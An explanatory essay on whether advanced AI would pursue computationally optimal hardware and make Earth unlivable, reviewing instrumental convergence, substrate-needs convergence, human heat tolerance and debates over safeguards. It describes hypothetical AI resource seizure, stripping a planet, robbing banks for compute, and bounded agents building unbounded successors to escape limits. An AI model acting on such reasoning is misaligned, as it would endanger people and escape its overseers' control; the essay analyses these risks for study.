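# Whether advanced AI would converge on physically optimal hardware and make Earth unlivable

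## The claim and what it assumes

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long worried that an AI indifferent to people might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. In one version of this worry, almost any AI able to carry out its own plans would do better with cheaper and faster computing, and the hardware that computes best needs surroundings in which people cannot live. On this view, an AI with enough power would therefore remake the Earth to suit its hardware, or use up what life here depends on, and people would die as a result.

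The argument has no standard text. *Prediction*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, argues from an AI's goals. It says that whatever an AI wants, unless it is in a hurry, it should first make itself smarter. That takes computing power, so the Earth's surface ends up as a giant computer, and living things die because they are in the way or because the heat kills them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the educational site AISafety.info, makes the more general claim that the conditions that keep humans alive are unlikely to be the ones most useful to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Remmelt Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* does not rely on goals. It argues that the machine parts that last are those that happen to create the conditions for making more of them, and that the planet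 drifts towards those conditions whether or not any AI planned it.

Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. More efficient computation helps with almost any goal, or else selection among machines favours it without anyone aiming at it.
2. Given the laws of physics, some hardware and some surroundings are much better for computing than others.
3. Those surroundings are hostile to life.
4. An AI could afford to build them.
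5. It would build them where humans live, or out of things humans need.

Step 1 can come true in two ways. An AI might seek efficiency because it has goals to serve, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, or efficient machinery might outlast and outnumber the rest, which is close to what Forrest Landry and Ellen call "substrate-needs convergence". Steps 2 and 3 depend on physics and biology, step 4 on cost, and step 5 on where the AI puts things. Steps 4 and 5 need their own arguments, which is easy to miss when moving from step 3 to the conclusion.

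### A laptop in a small room

A laptop that draws 50 watts can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its *substrate* is the physical material and machinery that the computation runs on, mainly silicon chips with some copper and plastic around them. (The substrate of human thought is brain tissue.) Its *throughput* is the number of operations it completes each second, say a trillion. *Computational efficiency* means useful operations per unit of a scarce input, so any figure for it has to name the input. This laptop manages 20 billion operations per joule, a joule being one watt for one second. It might rank quite differently against other machines per kilogram or per dollar.

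Practically all of the 50 watts a laptop uses ends up as waste heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about data centres, that every joule that goes into a server eventually enters the environment as heat. In a sealed room with 30 cubic metres of air, 50 watts would warm the air by 1 °C about every twelve minutes if the walls absorbed none of the heat. In practice the walls absorb most of it, so the air warms much more slowly.

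Suppose a new computer does twice as many operations per joule as one that draws 50 watts. Its owner can do the same work on 25 watts and heat the room less, or do twice the work on 50 watts and heat the room as much as before. The argument about AI assumes something like the second choice, made repeatedly. Zhu and Zhu expect this too, and call it a form of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper to use. In their model, AI first saves energy by running the economy better and then, if nothing restrains it, expands until its own computing uses far more energy than it saves. They chose the model's turning points for illustration, so it describes a possibility and doesn't predict when it would happen.

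They also compare the power use of a human brain, about 20 watts, with that of a modern AI chip, upwards of 1,000 watts. Comparing efficiency would also require measuring how much useful work each does, and people disagree about what to count. Today's machines clearly have a great deal of room to improve, since they release far more heat than the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information can give off.

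### What people need

The human body also produces heat. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in an average of about 100 watts, roughly the power used by two laptops, and nearly all of it must leave the body as heat to keep the core near 37 °C. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body loses heat mainly by sweating, which cools it only if the sweat evaporates. Researchers therefore often state the limits of human heat tolerance in *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. This reading combines heat and humidity, and is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach.

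Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, puts the theoretical limit of human heat tolerance at a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C. Above that, even a healthy adult at rest cannot shed heat fast enough to survive for long. According to *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*, weather records from South Asia and around the Persian Gulf already show brief spells close to this limit, and in a few places above it.

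Experiments suggest that people start to overheat at lower temperatures. In some climate-chamber trials that Marino reviews, the body temperatures of volunteers doing light activity rose without levelling off at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C. *How hot is too hot for people?*, a review of such limits, puts the limit at an air temperature of 39.5 °C for a healthy young adult in a T-shirt and shorts, moving about gently indoors in still air at 50% humidity. That is a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.5 °C, which agrees well with the chamber results. In the experiments in *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, older people had lower limits than young adults in every condition tested.

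People can survive some rise in core temperature, and some of the spread in published heat limits comes from researchers asking different questions. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* models who would survive a given number of hours. Its wet-bulb limit for six hours in very humid shade is within about a degree of the old 35 °C figure. In very hot, dry air, the limit drops to between 25.8 and 31.3 °C for young adults and between 21.9 and 27.8 °C for older ones. An older adult in the shade at 10% humidity would not survive six hours at air temperatures above 46.4 °C, although the 35 °C rule implies a limit of more than 60 °C. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* tests a milder limit, whether someone producing 155 watts of body heat in light daily activity can keep their core temperature below 38 °C for six hours.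 At air temperatures of 50 °C and above, this was not possible at any humidity.

*HomoTherm* compares four models, three of which put the survivable wet-bulb limit above 37 °C, partly because they let the skin warm up as the body does. The limit is therefore uncertain by several degrees. This matters a great deal for climate policy but little here, because an environment 30 degrees hotter than a bad day in the Gulf would be unsurvivable under all of these models. More importantly, the models all describe an unprotected body. People with air conditioning can survive otherwise lethal weather for as long as they have power, water and food.

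People also need oxygen and liquid water. Air at sea level is 21% oxygen, and people in the highest permanent towns, at around 5,000 metres, live on a little over half the sea-level supply. Marino cites a minimum water intake of about a litre a day at rest in mild conditions, rising to 4 litres or more for someone active in the heat.

Each person needs a hundred watts of food energy, which is trivial by industrial standards, but growing that food takes far more energy in sunlight. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and sunlight reaches the ground at something like 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Each person's food therefore depends on about 400 kilowatts of sunlight. An AI that took the sunlight would starve almost everyone, even if it left the air and the temperature alone.

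### Altering Earth, taking from it, or leaving it

An AI could leave human conditions behind in three ways, and only two of them endanger people.

AISafety.info imagines that advanced AI could cover the Earth's surface in data centres, power plants and factories and scorch it with their waste heat, or, at the other extreme, chill the planet nearly to absolute zero to make computing efficient. The Daily Grail quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessing on a podcast that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", though he immediately added that he did not know.

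Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a small team that tried to work out how much Earth would have to be altered to kill everyone. He describes the result in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave some places habitable, perhaps only near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave none. Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is a real difficulty for the view that humans would die as a by-product of an AI's activity. But the team studied nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and assumed an AI that has to hide from human monitors and talk humans into helping. They did not study an AI that already runs the world's industry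 and keeps doubling it. Unintended harm is much easier to imagine in that situation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought that a climate wrecked by the by-products of rapid industrial growth was a more plausible cause of death than anything done to the Sun.

The second way is to take what people depend on. In Soares's example, if an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast mass of orbiting collectors that captures most of its light, the Earth freezes, even if nobody intended it. An AI might also burn plants and animals as fuel, or take the planet apart for raw materials. In these cases the ideal temperature for a computer hardly matters, because the harm comes from the AI taking energy and matter that people need to live.

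The AI could instead leave Earth. A computer in the cold beyond Neptune would satisfy the first four steps of the argument without harming anyone. Companies already find computing in space attractive for their own reasons. Fortune (2026) quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX launches rockets, predicting in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and saying that computing cannot grow very much on Earth. Zhu and Zhu see the move as a quarantine that would keep the heat of computing out of the biosphere, though they warn that cooling is hard in a vacuum.

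A reader of *Prediction* argued in a comment that an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would do better to put its machines in orbit around the Sun than on Earth, because a solid ball has the least surface for its volume and so is the worst shape for getting rid of heat. The post's author partly agreed, replying that a swarm around the Sun might be best in the long run but that covering the Earth's surface would be a step on the way. Much of step 5 depends on which would come first, since moving the machines to space does people no good if the AI uses up the Earth to get them there. Building in space is also safe only up to a point, because enough collectors near the Sun would shade the Earth.

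### Inevitable, or a pressure to hold back

People who make this argument differ in what they claim. In the strong version, human extinction is inevitable once a certain kind of AI exists. Ellen defines artificial general intelligence as learning machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself, writes that it "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans", and reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

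The weak version of the claim is that efficiency steadily pushes against the conditions humans need, and that something has to hold it back, such as the AI's own values, human control, or distance from Earth.

Many well-known warnings fall between the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls extinction the "default outcome", and its research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments step in. AISafety.info lists several ways extinction might not happen. People might never build a superintelligence, or they might manage to give it human values, control it, or stop it partway. It might also turn out to care about people just a little.

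The strong version needs all five steps to hold without exception. Every sufficiently capable AI must keep pushing for efficiency, and the conditions it pushes for must be outside the range humans can live in, with no second-best that people could share. Cost must never stop it, and no AI may settle for building elsewhere. The claim also assumes, though the list omits it, that nothing can hold the pressure back for ever. A commenter on Ellen's post challenged this premise, arguing that a single workable escape would refute the claim, and suggested several, including an AI that keeps most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets. Ellen replied that the commenter was assuming an AI that stays reliably on humanity's side, which is the point in dispute. That is fair as far as it goes, but Ellen still has to show that no arrangement could ever withstand the pressure, which is much harder than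 showing that the pressure exists.

In the weak version, steps 1, 3 and 5 need to hold only as tendencies. Step 2 could even be false, because enough ordinary data centres could still overheat a planet if nothing ever outperforms silicon. Step 4 then determines how fast the pressure builds.

The strong version is also harder to be confident in because all five of its steps must hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure of all five, and being 95% sure of all five requires being about 99% sure of each. None of this limits the danger from AI in general, since this chain of steps is only one way to reach the same outcome. Soares, for instance, thinks an indifferent superintelligence would have a reason to get rid of people even if its computers ran best at room temperature, because a species that has just built one superintelligence might build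 another.

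## Why a goal-directed AI would want more efficient hardware

The argument that an AI's goals would push it towards better hardware is almost two decades old. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to use resources efficiently and to acquire more of them.

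His reasoning starts with self-improvement. An AI with a goal picks the actions that best serve that goal, and getting better at choosing and acting improves every later action. Part of this improvement is making its preferences consistent, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one to the next, wasting petrol. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind behaves as if it gave each possible future a score, called its *utility*, and always took the action with the highest expected score.

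### Equal returns at the margin

An agent like this also has a rule for dividing its resources. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived the rule for two programs sharing a fixed amount of memory. Suppose they share 30 megabytes, and with s megabytes the first program takes 100/s seconds to run and the second takes 400/s. An even split gives a total running time of about 33 seconds, while giving 10 megabytes to the first and 20 to the second gives the minimum, 30 seconds. At that point an extra megabyte would save either program about one second, so moving memory between them gains nothing. If U is the agent's utility and s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, the condition is ∂U/∂s₁ = ∂U/∂s₂. He called this the "resource balance principle" and applied it to many problems, including how long a program should spend learning, how big an animal's heart should be compared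 with its lungs, and how a company should divide its budget.

He then let the AI choose its hardware as well as its software. The choice might be as coarse as how many Dell PCs to wire together or as fine as where to put each atom. The AI would use the same rule to decide how many processors to have, how much memory to give them, and how to deliver power and remove heat. He said that many people who have asked what the ultimate hardware would be conclude that power is the main limit. Only erasing information unavoidably produces heat, so an efficient machine would use reversible computing. It would run a calculation forwards, copy out the answer, and run the calculation backwards to recover nearly all the energy.

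In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) already expected the drive to efficiency to have physical results, including atomically precise structures and "adiabatic" action, meaning movements gentle enough to lose almost no energy as heat. He told the Stanford audience that if a machine knows where every atom is, it can form a chemical bond slowly and store the energy released, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes.

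Omohundro used as an example a computer made of tiny mechanical rods, designed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres across and does a billion operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt. It therefore does roughly 17 million billion operations per joule, compared with 20 billion for the laptop described earlier, though the operations may not be comparable. Drexler, who was in the room, objected that Omohundro was overstating what a companion design, a tabletop factory, could do. Drexler said it could make only a limited class of things, "and certainly not reversibly".

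The imagined factory would run on acetone and air and be air-cooled, and the imagined computer would be a one-kilowatt device for the home. An AI could therefore want hardware vastly better than today's without needing an environment hostile to humans.

Efficiency alone would leave more for everyone else, since an AI could do the same work with less. The problem arises when the AI is also driven to acquire more resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It would try to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards winning. Because its goal doesn't limit it to what it already owns, it would also want more computers, and money for chess books and tutors, and might break into machines or rob banks to get them. Omohundro proposed giving such systems goals that include other people's interests, and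 surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

### Matter into infrastructure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without any urge to do it. He expected many AIs to share the aims of acquiring resources and "technological perfection", which means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into whatever the AI values.

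Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would want more computing than it needed to run its own mind. More computing would let it think faster and for longer, or run simulated civilisations if it valued those. It could use spare matter for backups and defences. Once it could build a self-copying space probe, a single successful launch would open up much of the observable universe, so even slightly useful resources would be worth collecting. He pictured its infrastructure spreading outward as a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest everything else and use it to guard the planet and work out better uses for it.

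Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls the danger to people "infrastructure profusion", which *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to the book, summarises as an AI putting most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense. But his 2012 argument is mainly about what he calls a singleton, an AI with no serious opposition. He allows that an AI without easy ways of gathering resources, or one competing with equals, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

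### A universe with two regions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to help prove or refute claims like this. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent can act in each region separately, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on their final states. The regions affect one another only through a shared pool of resources, so the agent can use what it gains in one region to act in another.

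The argument relies largely on the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan in some region that may need resources to start but uses none of them up and produces new ones. Solar panels are one example. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, so it values every possible state of that region equally. If the region offers a cheap lunch, and the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan interferes with the region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it has more to gain elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

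Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently. Flipping another bit from 0 to 1 or back takes one unit of energy. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighting each region by how much it cares about that region.

Suppose there are two regions, Work and Home. Work has 20 bits, half of them 1s, and the agent values each 1 there at one point. Home, where the people live, has 10 bits in some pattern that suits them, and the agent gives those bits no weight. The agent starts with no energy.

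| What the agent does | Home bits burnt | 1s in Work at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Home alone, burns five of Work's 0s to flip the other five | 0 | 15 |
| Burns half of Home, flips five 0s, then burns two more and flips two | 5 | 17 |
| Burns all of Home and flips every 0 in Work | 10 | 20 |

The agent strips Home because doing so gains it five points, not out of malice. If it instead valued 1s in Home at two points each, it would use up bits in Work to fill Home with 1s, which would also erase the residents' pattern. The residents would be safe if the agent valued Home as it is at more than the five points it could gain by stripping it.

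How many of Home's bits the agent burns depends on how many 0s it has to flip and how many flips it gets per bit. If Work had started with only four 0s, the agent would have needed just four of Home's bits and had no reason to touch the other six. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume one flip per burnt bit. If better hardware allowed two, the agent would burn only five Home bits in the original example. But it would burn all ten again if a larger Work region had twenty or more 0s to flip, so better hardware spares Home bits only if there is a limit to what the agent wants done.

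The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the agent is highly idealised: it knows the rules perfectly, has unlimited time to think, and isn't made of anything in the universe it acts on. They think an approximate maximiser would also strip a region of resources if it could work out how. The model still implies that anyone who expects a powerful maximiser to leave a region alone must show either that the agent values the region as it is, or that exploiting it takes more resources than it yields, which in Earth's case is a question about physics and economics.

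### If the goals were random

Showing that a resource would be useful for most goals doesn't show that most agents would pursue it. They might have better options, or getting it might require giving up too much.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the inference by supposing that a superintelligence's basic desires are picked at random. He finds that such an AI would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or leave it more choices later. But a bias here only means that a choice is more likely than it would be if all the options were equally likely, so with four options, a 26% chance of choosing one counts as a bias. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think such an AI is more likely than not to choose technological innovation or the acquisition of resources, both of which the argument about hardware requires.

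The weak point in Gallow's argument is that it draws an agent's desires for different outcomes independently, even when the outcomes are similar. Real goals tend to favor many similar outcomes. An AI that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with a thousand and one, and more energy and better machines generally help with goals like that.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes we don't know an agent's goals, but finds more support for the idea that it would seek power. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one path keeps open every option that another does and adds more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it, though not certain to. If a path widens the agent's range in every direction, such an agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept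 some loss or risk to do so. Tarsney's examples of what might widen the range this way include energy and computing power, though Tarsney admits this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Doubling operations per joule without giving anything up would come close. Rebuilding the world's chip factories would not, because it ties up resources the agent could have used for something else.

Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first path, where it is certain to succeed, because its chance on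 the second is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second path, where its chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which path gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

The incompleteness matters less for an AI with a real prospect of near-absolute power, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. It matters more in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts the usual argument that advanced AIs must do so. Nor does Tarsney claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals. Developers choose which goals to train for, although training doesn't always produce them.

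A more radical objection is that nothing could maximise in the way these models require, because the possible outcomes of real actions multiply too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all. Heylighen (2026) makes this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* and concludes that it rules out convergence on shared instrumental goals. Heylighen also argues that large language models have no drive to compete for resources because their goals come from users' prompts. The point about computation is fair against a perfect maximiser but much weaker against a rough one. Companies can't calculate the value of every possible future either, yet they still cut their energy bills and buy more machines. The source of a goal also matters little. Tarsney describes agents built by giving a language model an objective, letting it write a plan and then carrying out the plan automatically. Such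 an agent would have a reason to seek better hardware if that would help with its objective, even if the objective came from a user.

### Goals that can be met

Bostrom thinks that even an AI asked to make just 32 paperclips might have a use for a planet full of computers. After making the paperclips, it could keep checking that there were 32, and each check would make success slightly more certain. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site written largely by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers even a superintelligence that only wants one button kept pressed.

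But Bostrom's example works only if using extra resources sacrifices nothing the AI cares about. Raising the chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99999% adds less than a millionth to its expected score. If the AI counts using a tonne of steel as even a millionth as bad as failing, it won't use a tonne on that check. Very weak preferences of this kind would therefore restrain an AI with a modest goal, provided someone had managed to build them in.

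Another approach is to build an AI that doesn't maximise at all. The economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", carrying out any plan that is good enough. The reply associated with Yudkowsky is that a limit on one AI need not bind its successors, since a bounded agent might build an unbounded one to do its job. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise mention in passing that building a powerful sub-agent is a "surefire way to satisfice". For example, an AI told to keep a building's electricity bill under a certain figure could do so by building a cleverer AI and instructing it to drive the bill as low as possible.

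Satisficing doesn't favour building a superintelligence either. Turning down the heating would also meet the AI's goal, and is much easier. So the reply shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, which is enough to worry a designer, but it doesn't show that bounded AIs would usually produce unbounded ones. That depends on how the AI searches for plans and whether it finds a modest one first.

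### Where improvement stops

An AI that wants better hardware would not necessarily want the best hardware physics allows. Research, new factories and time spent waiting all use resources, and by the resource balance principle, those resources have to serve the AI's goals as well there as they would elsewhere. Omohundro applied this reasoning to thought itself. An AI could think about how to think, and then think about that, but at some point acting is worth more than further planning. Similarly, it should stop improving its hardware when the next gain is worth less than the resources it requires.

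Omohundro describes efficiency as a one-off cost with benefits over a system's whole lifetime, so how much efficiency is worth buying depends heavily on how long that lifetime is. If an AI has a fixed amount of computing to do each year and an annual energy bill of 100 units, and each doubling of its operations per joule costs 100 units, the first doubling saves 50 units a year, the second 25, and the third 12.5. Over ten years, the third doubling saves 125 units, which is more than it costs, but the fourth saves only 62.5. The AI therefore stops at eight times its original efficiency, even if physics would permit more. If the work will last a thousand years, it stops after nine doublings, at 512 times its original efficiency.

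An AI that discounts the future behaves much like one with a deadline. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, it treats a permanent saving as worth about ten years of that saving, so it also stops after three doublings. Bostrom points out that discounting doesn't give an expanding AI a date at which to stop, because it reduces the present value of the resources a future probe will use as much as that of the resources the probe will gather. He is right, but discounting still rules out projects that take a long time to recover the resources put into them, no matter when the AI considers them. He also notes that an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped for other reasons, such as having no use for it or fearing that it would threaten the AI's own stability.

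An AI that wants as much computing as possible from a fixed supply of energy gains more from each doubling of efficiency than from the one before. If it starts with 100 units of output a year, the first doubling adds 100 units a year, the second 200 and the third 400. If every doubling took the same amount of output to achieve, the AI would keep going until it reached the physical limit. Doublings probably get harder, though. If the first takes 100 units of output and each later one takes ten times as much as the last, an AI looking ahead ten years stops after two doublings, and one looking ahead a thousand years stops after five. These numbers are invented, but with other numbers the stopping point would still depend on how quickly doublings get harder, how far ahead the AI looks, and whether there is a limit to the work it wants done.

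The last improvements in efficiency are the hardest to justify, because hardware that already achieves 99% of what physics allows can gain only about 1% more. For an AI running a few data centres, that gain would rarely justify building a new kind of factory, let alone remaking a planet. For an AI expecting to use the energy of a galaxy, it would justify almost any amount of research. Pursuing the physical optimum is therefore most plausible for the kind of AI Bostrom had in mind, with unlimited aims and a very long future. Other AIs would have reason to stop earlier, although one with rivals might have to keep improving its hardware to avoid being displaced.

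## Selection among machines without any plan

Better hardware could spread among machines even if no AI aimed for it. Eyes evolved without any animal planning them, because animals that saw slightly better left more offspring and the improvements added up. Landry and Ellen's theory of substrate-needs convergence applies similar reasoning to machines.

The theory covers only AI that can keep itself going without people. In Ellen's fullest account, *The Control Problem* (2023), that means running the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines that its parts come from. A company that had automated everything from mining to repairs would qualify, but a chatbot on rented servers doesn't.

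Parts wear out, so such a system has to keep making new ones, and the new ones differ from the old. Software learns, factories change their methods, and existing parts end up in new combinations. Every part also has side effects. Suppose an AI runs a thousand smelters, and the software controlling one of them learns to skip cleaning a filter. That smelter runs for more hours a year and makes more metal. If the AI copies its most productive software to new smelters, more of them skip the cleaning and the air gets dirtier, though nobody chose this. Ellen expects this to happen with innumerable side effects at once. Side effects that help produce more of the parts that cause them become common, and the surroundings gradually shift towards the conditions those parts need, which Ellen believes are lethal to people.

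An AI that cared about people would try to stop this. It would have to sense what its parts were doing to the world, model the effects, compare them with its values and correct them. Ellen argues that each stage misses something, whereas selection acts on every physical effect, measured or not.

Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the theory in nine steps. The fifth is that, to preserve its original goals, an AI would need more control than any system could have. Ellen agrees that this is the crux. Petillo argues only that it is plausible. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen replied that there was no point moving on to a formal version until people understood the premises.

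A proof would have to show at least three things. First, the machines have heritable variation, meaning differences that pass from one generation of parts to the next. Second, those differences affect how many copies each part leaves (differential copying). Third, error correction is limited, so that no possible safeguard could remove harmful variants as fast as they spread.

### Less than 500 years

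Landry's estimate of less than 500 years to extinction is far shorter than the 3.7 billion years life took to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be quicker. They would start with working software and factories. Standardised hardware would let them copy code without moving much matter. They could make new hardware in days or months, while people take decades to raise a new generation. Finally, Earth's conditions are much further from what machines need than from what living things need, so machines would change the planet more.

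A head start, fast copying and short generations are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals did, but they aren't enough to estimate how much faster. The gap between today's Earth and the ideal conditions for machines could even make the process slower, since there would be more to change.

Suppose one part in a million has a quirk that lets it leave 1% more copies per generation than other parts do. Parts with the quirk will make up half the population after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390, generations. The table shows how long this takes for different advantages and generation lengths.

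| Extra copies per generation | New generation every month | New generation every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 years | 725 years |
| 1% | 116 years | 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 1,150 years | 69,000 years |

Landry's figure is therefore possible, but so is one a hundred times longer. Software can go through a generation in much less than a month, while a chip factory takes years to build, so the figure depends heavily on which of them carries the dangerous variation. Ellen's four reasons don't include the size of the advantage or the rate at which new variants appear. The calculation also leaves out anything the AI does to stop the spread.

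### What machines inherit

Animals inherit their parents' mutations, but a factory prints every chip from a master pattern, so if one chip happens to run hot, the next won't inherit the fault. A quirk lasts only if it gets into the pattern, the factory's methods or the software, and an AI could closely monitor the master copies of all three. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a later post defending the theory, treats much of the machinery's physical layout as a kind of code that reproduction passes on. This makes sense if factories build new factories by copying themselves, but much less sense if they all work from one central library of designs.

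Selection favours effects that help a part's own copies more than they help other parts, such as clearing a forest to build more factories of the same type. Suppose instead that a part dries the air as a side effect, and that dry air is good for chips. Every chip factory on Earth benefits, including those that do nothing to dry the air, so the part gains no advantage over its rivals and selection doesn't make it more common.

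About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria began to build up in the atmosphere, and it was poisonous to much of the life around them. The oxygen was a waste product that built up because the bacteria flourished, not because they did better in air that contained it. Machines could also wreck the planet as a by-product of growth. This would be just as deadly, but it gives no reason to expect the planet to drift towards the best conditions for computing.

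### Catching the errors

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* objected that deliberate engineering is already much faster than selection. Ellen replied that selection is more thorough. She gave the example of the camera, which people designed far faster than evolution produced the eye, but which doesn't heal or clean itself. That is true, but a safeguard can be less thorough than selection as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they multiply.

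If the AI can recognise a variant, inspectors may need to destroy only a small share of its copies to eliminate it. If a variant leaves 1% more copies than normal in each generation, and inspectors find and destroy 2% of them, the variant dies out. In general, a variant that leaves a fraction s more copies than normal will dwindle if inspectors destroy more than s/(1 + s) of them.

Ellen's best point is that safeguards remove only the harmful variants the AI can recognise. The others are left to multiply, and even a tiny advantage is then enough for them to spread.

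The same commenter suggested catching simple copying errors with checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed. The commenter also proposed that many copies of the AI check one another and shut down any that had become corrupted. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* accepts that computers can easily correct flipped bits, but argues that the danger lies in learning, which changes code by design. If an AI learns a subtly harmful habit, a checksum will only confirm that every copy has the same habit.

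The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI can tell which of the things it learns are harmful. Landry thinks mathematics rules this out. Roman Yen, who summarises Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in a given way. But an AI can avoid having to judge every program by refusing to run any it can't prove safe. Linux already does this with small programs that users load into its core, and so rejects some harmless ones that its checker can't verify. Yen accepts that checks can work for certain programs, but thinks nobody could restrict a self-expanding AI to writing only those. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns what programs compute, not physical effects such as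 smelter emissions.

Petillo instead argues from chaos. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially, so no simulation stays accurate for long. If the world behaves the same way, an AI can't foresee the effects of its own actions. But people often control things they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point where small errors also grow, and its operators keep it there with short thruster burns every few weeks. Similarly, an AI could monitor people's health and the air they breathe, and act when either got worse, even if it hadn't foreseen the cause.

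Two of Ellen's arguments count against this. Ellen grants that an AI could measure and control temperature and pressure, but thinks that selection would also favour many other conditions that machine parts need, too many for the AI to detect and correct. Ellen also argues that by the time an AI has inspected a new piece of code, the code's effects may have spread beyond the AI's control. This delay is a serious problem with anything that copies itself in seconds, but a much smaller one with gradual changes to the air or soil.

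In *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up to the nine-step summary, Petillo argues that the usual examples of good engineering are too narrow. Aircraft engineers have become good at preventing crashes but have put little effort into steering how jets affect society, and some of those effects, such as military demand, probably shape the next generation of jets. An AI that ran the world's industry would have to manage wider effects like these too.

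The longest argument about safeguards is in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, where a critic, Dakara, proposed giving an AI a hundred layers of defence, so that if one failed the others would report it. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all hundred failing in the same year would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But failures are seldom independent. If the layers shared a mistaken assumption that had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of disabling all of them, the risk over 500 years would be about 5%, and adding layers wouldn't reduce it. One of the theory's defenders cited a Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, although both the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it. Ellen added that backups work well in aviation partly because the software isn't constantly changing.

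Petillo put the disagreement into a formula, y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is an AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent a measures how fast the AI's power to control itself grows with its capability, and b measures how fast the amount it has to control grows. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 2 scores 4 − 8 = −4, and more capable AIs do worse. If the exponents were swapped, it would score +4. The result depends on whether b is larger than a, and Petillo admits being unable to follow the mathematics that is supposed to show that it is.

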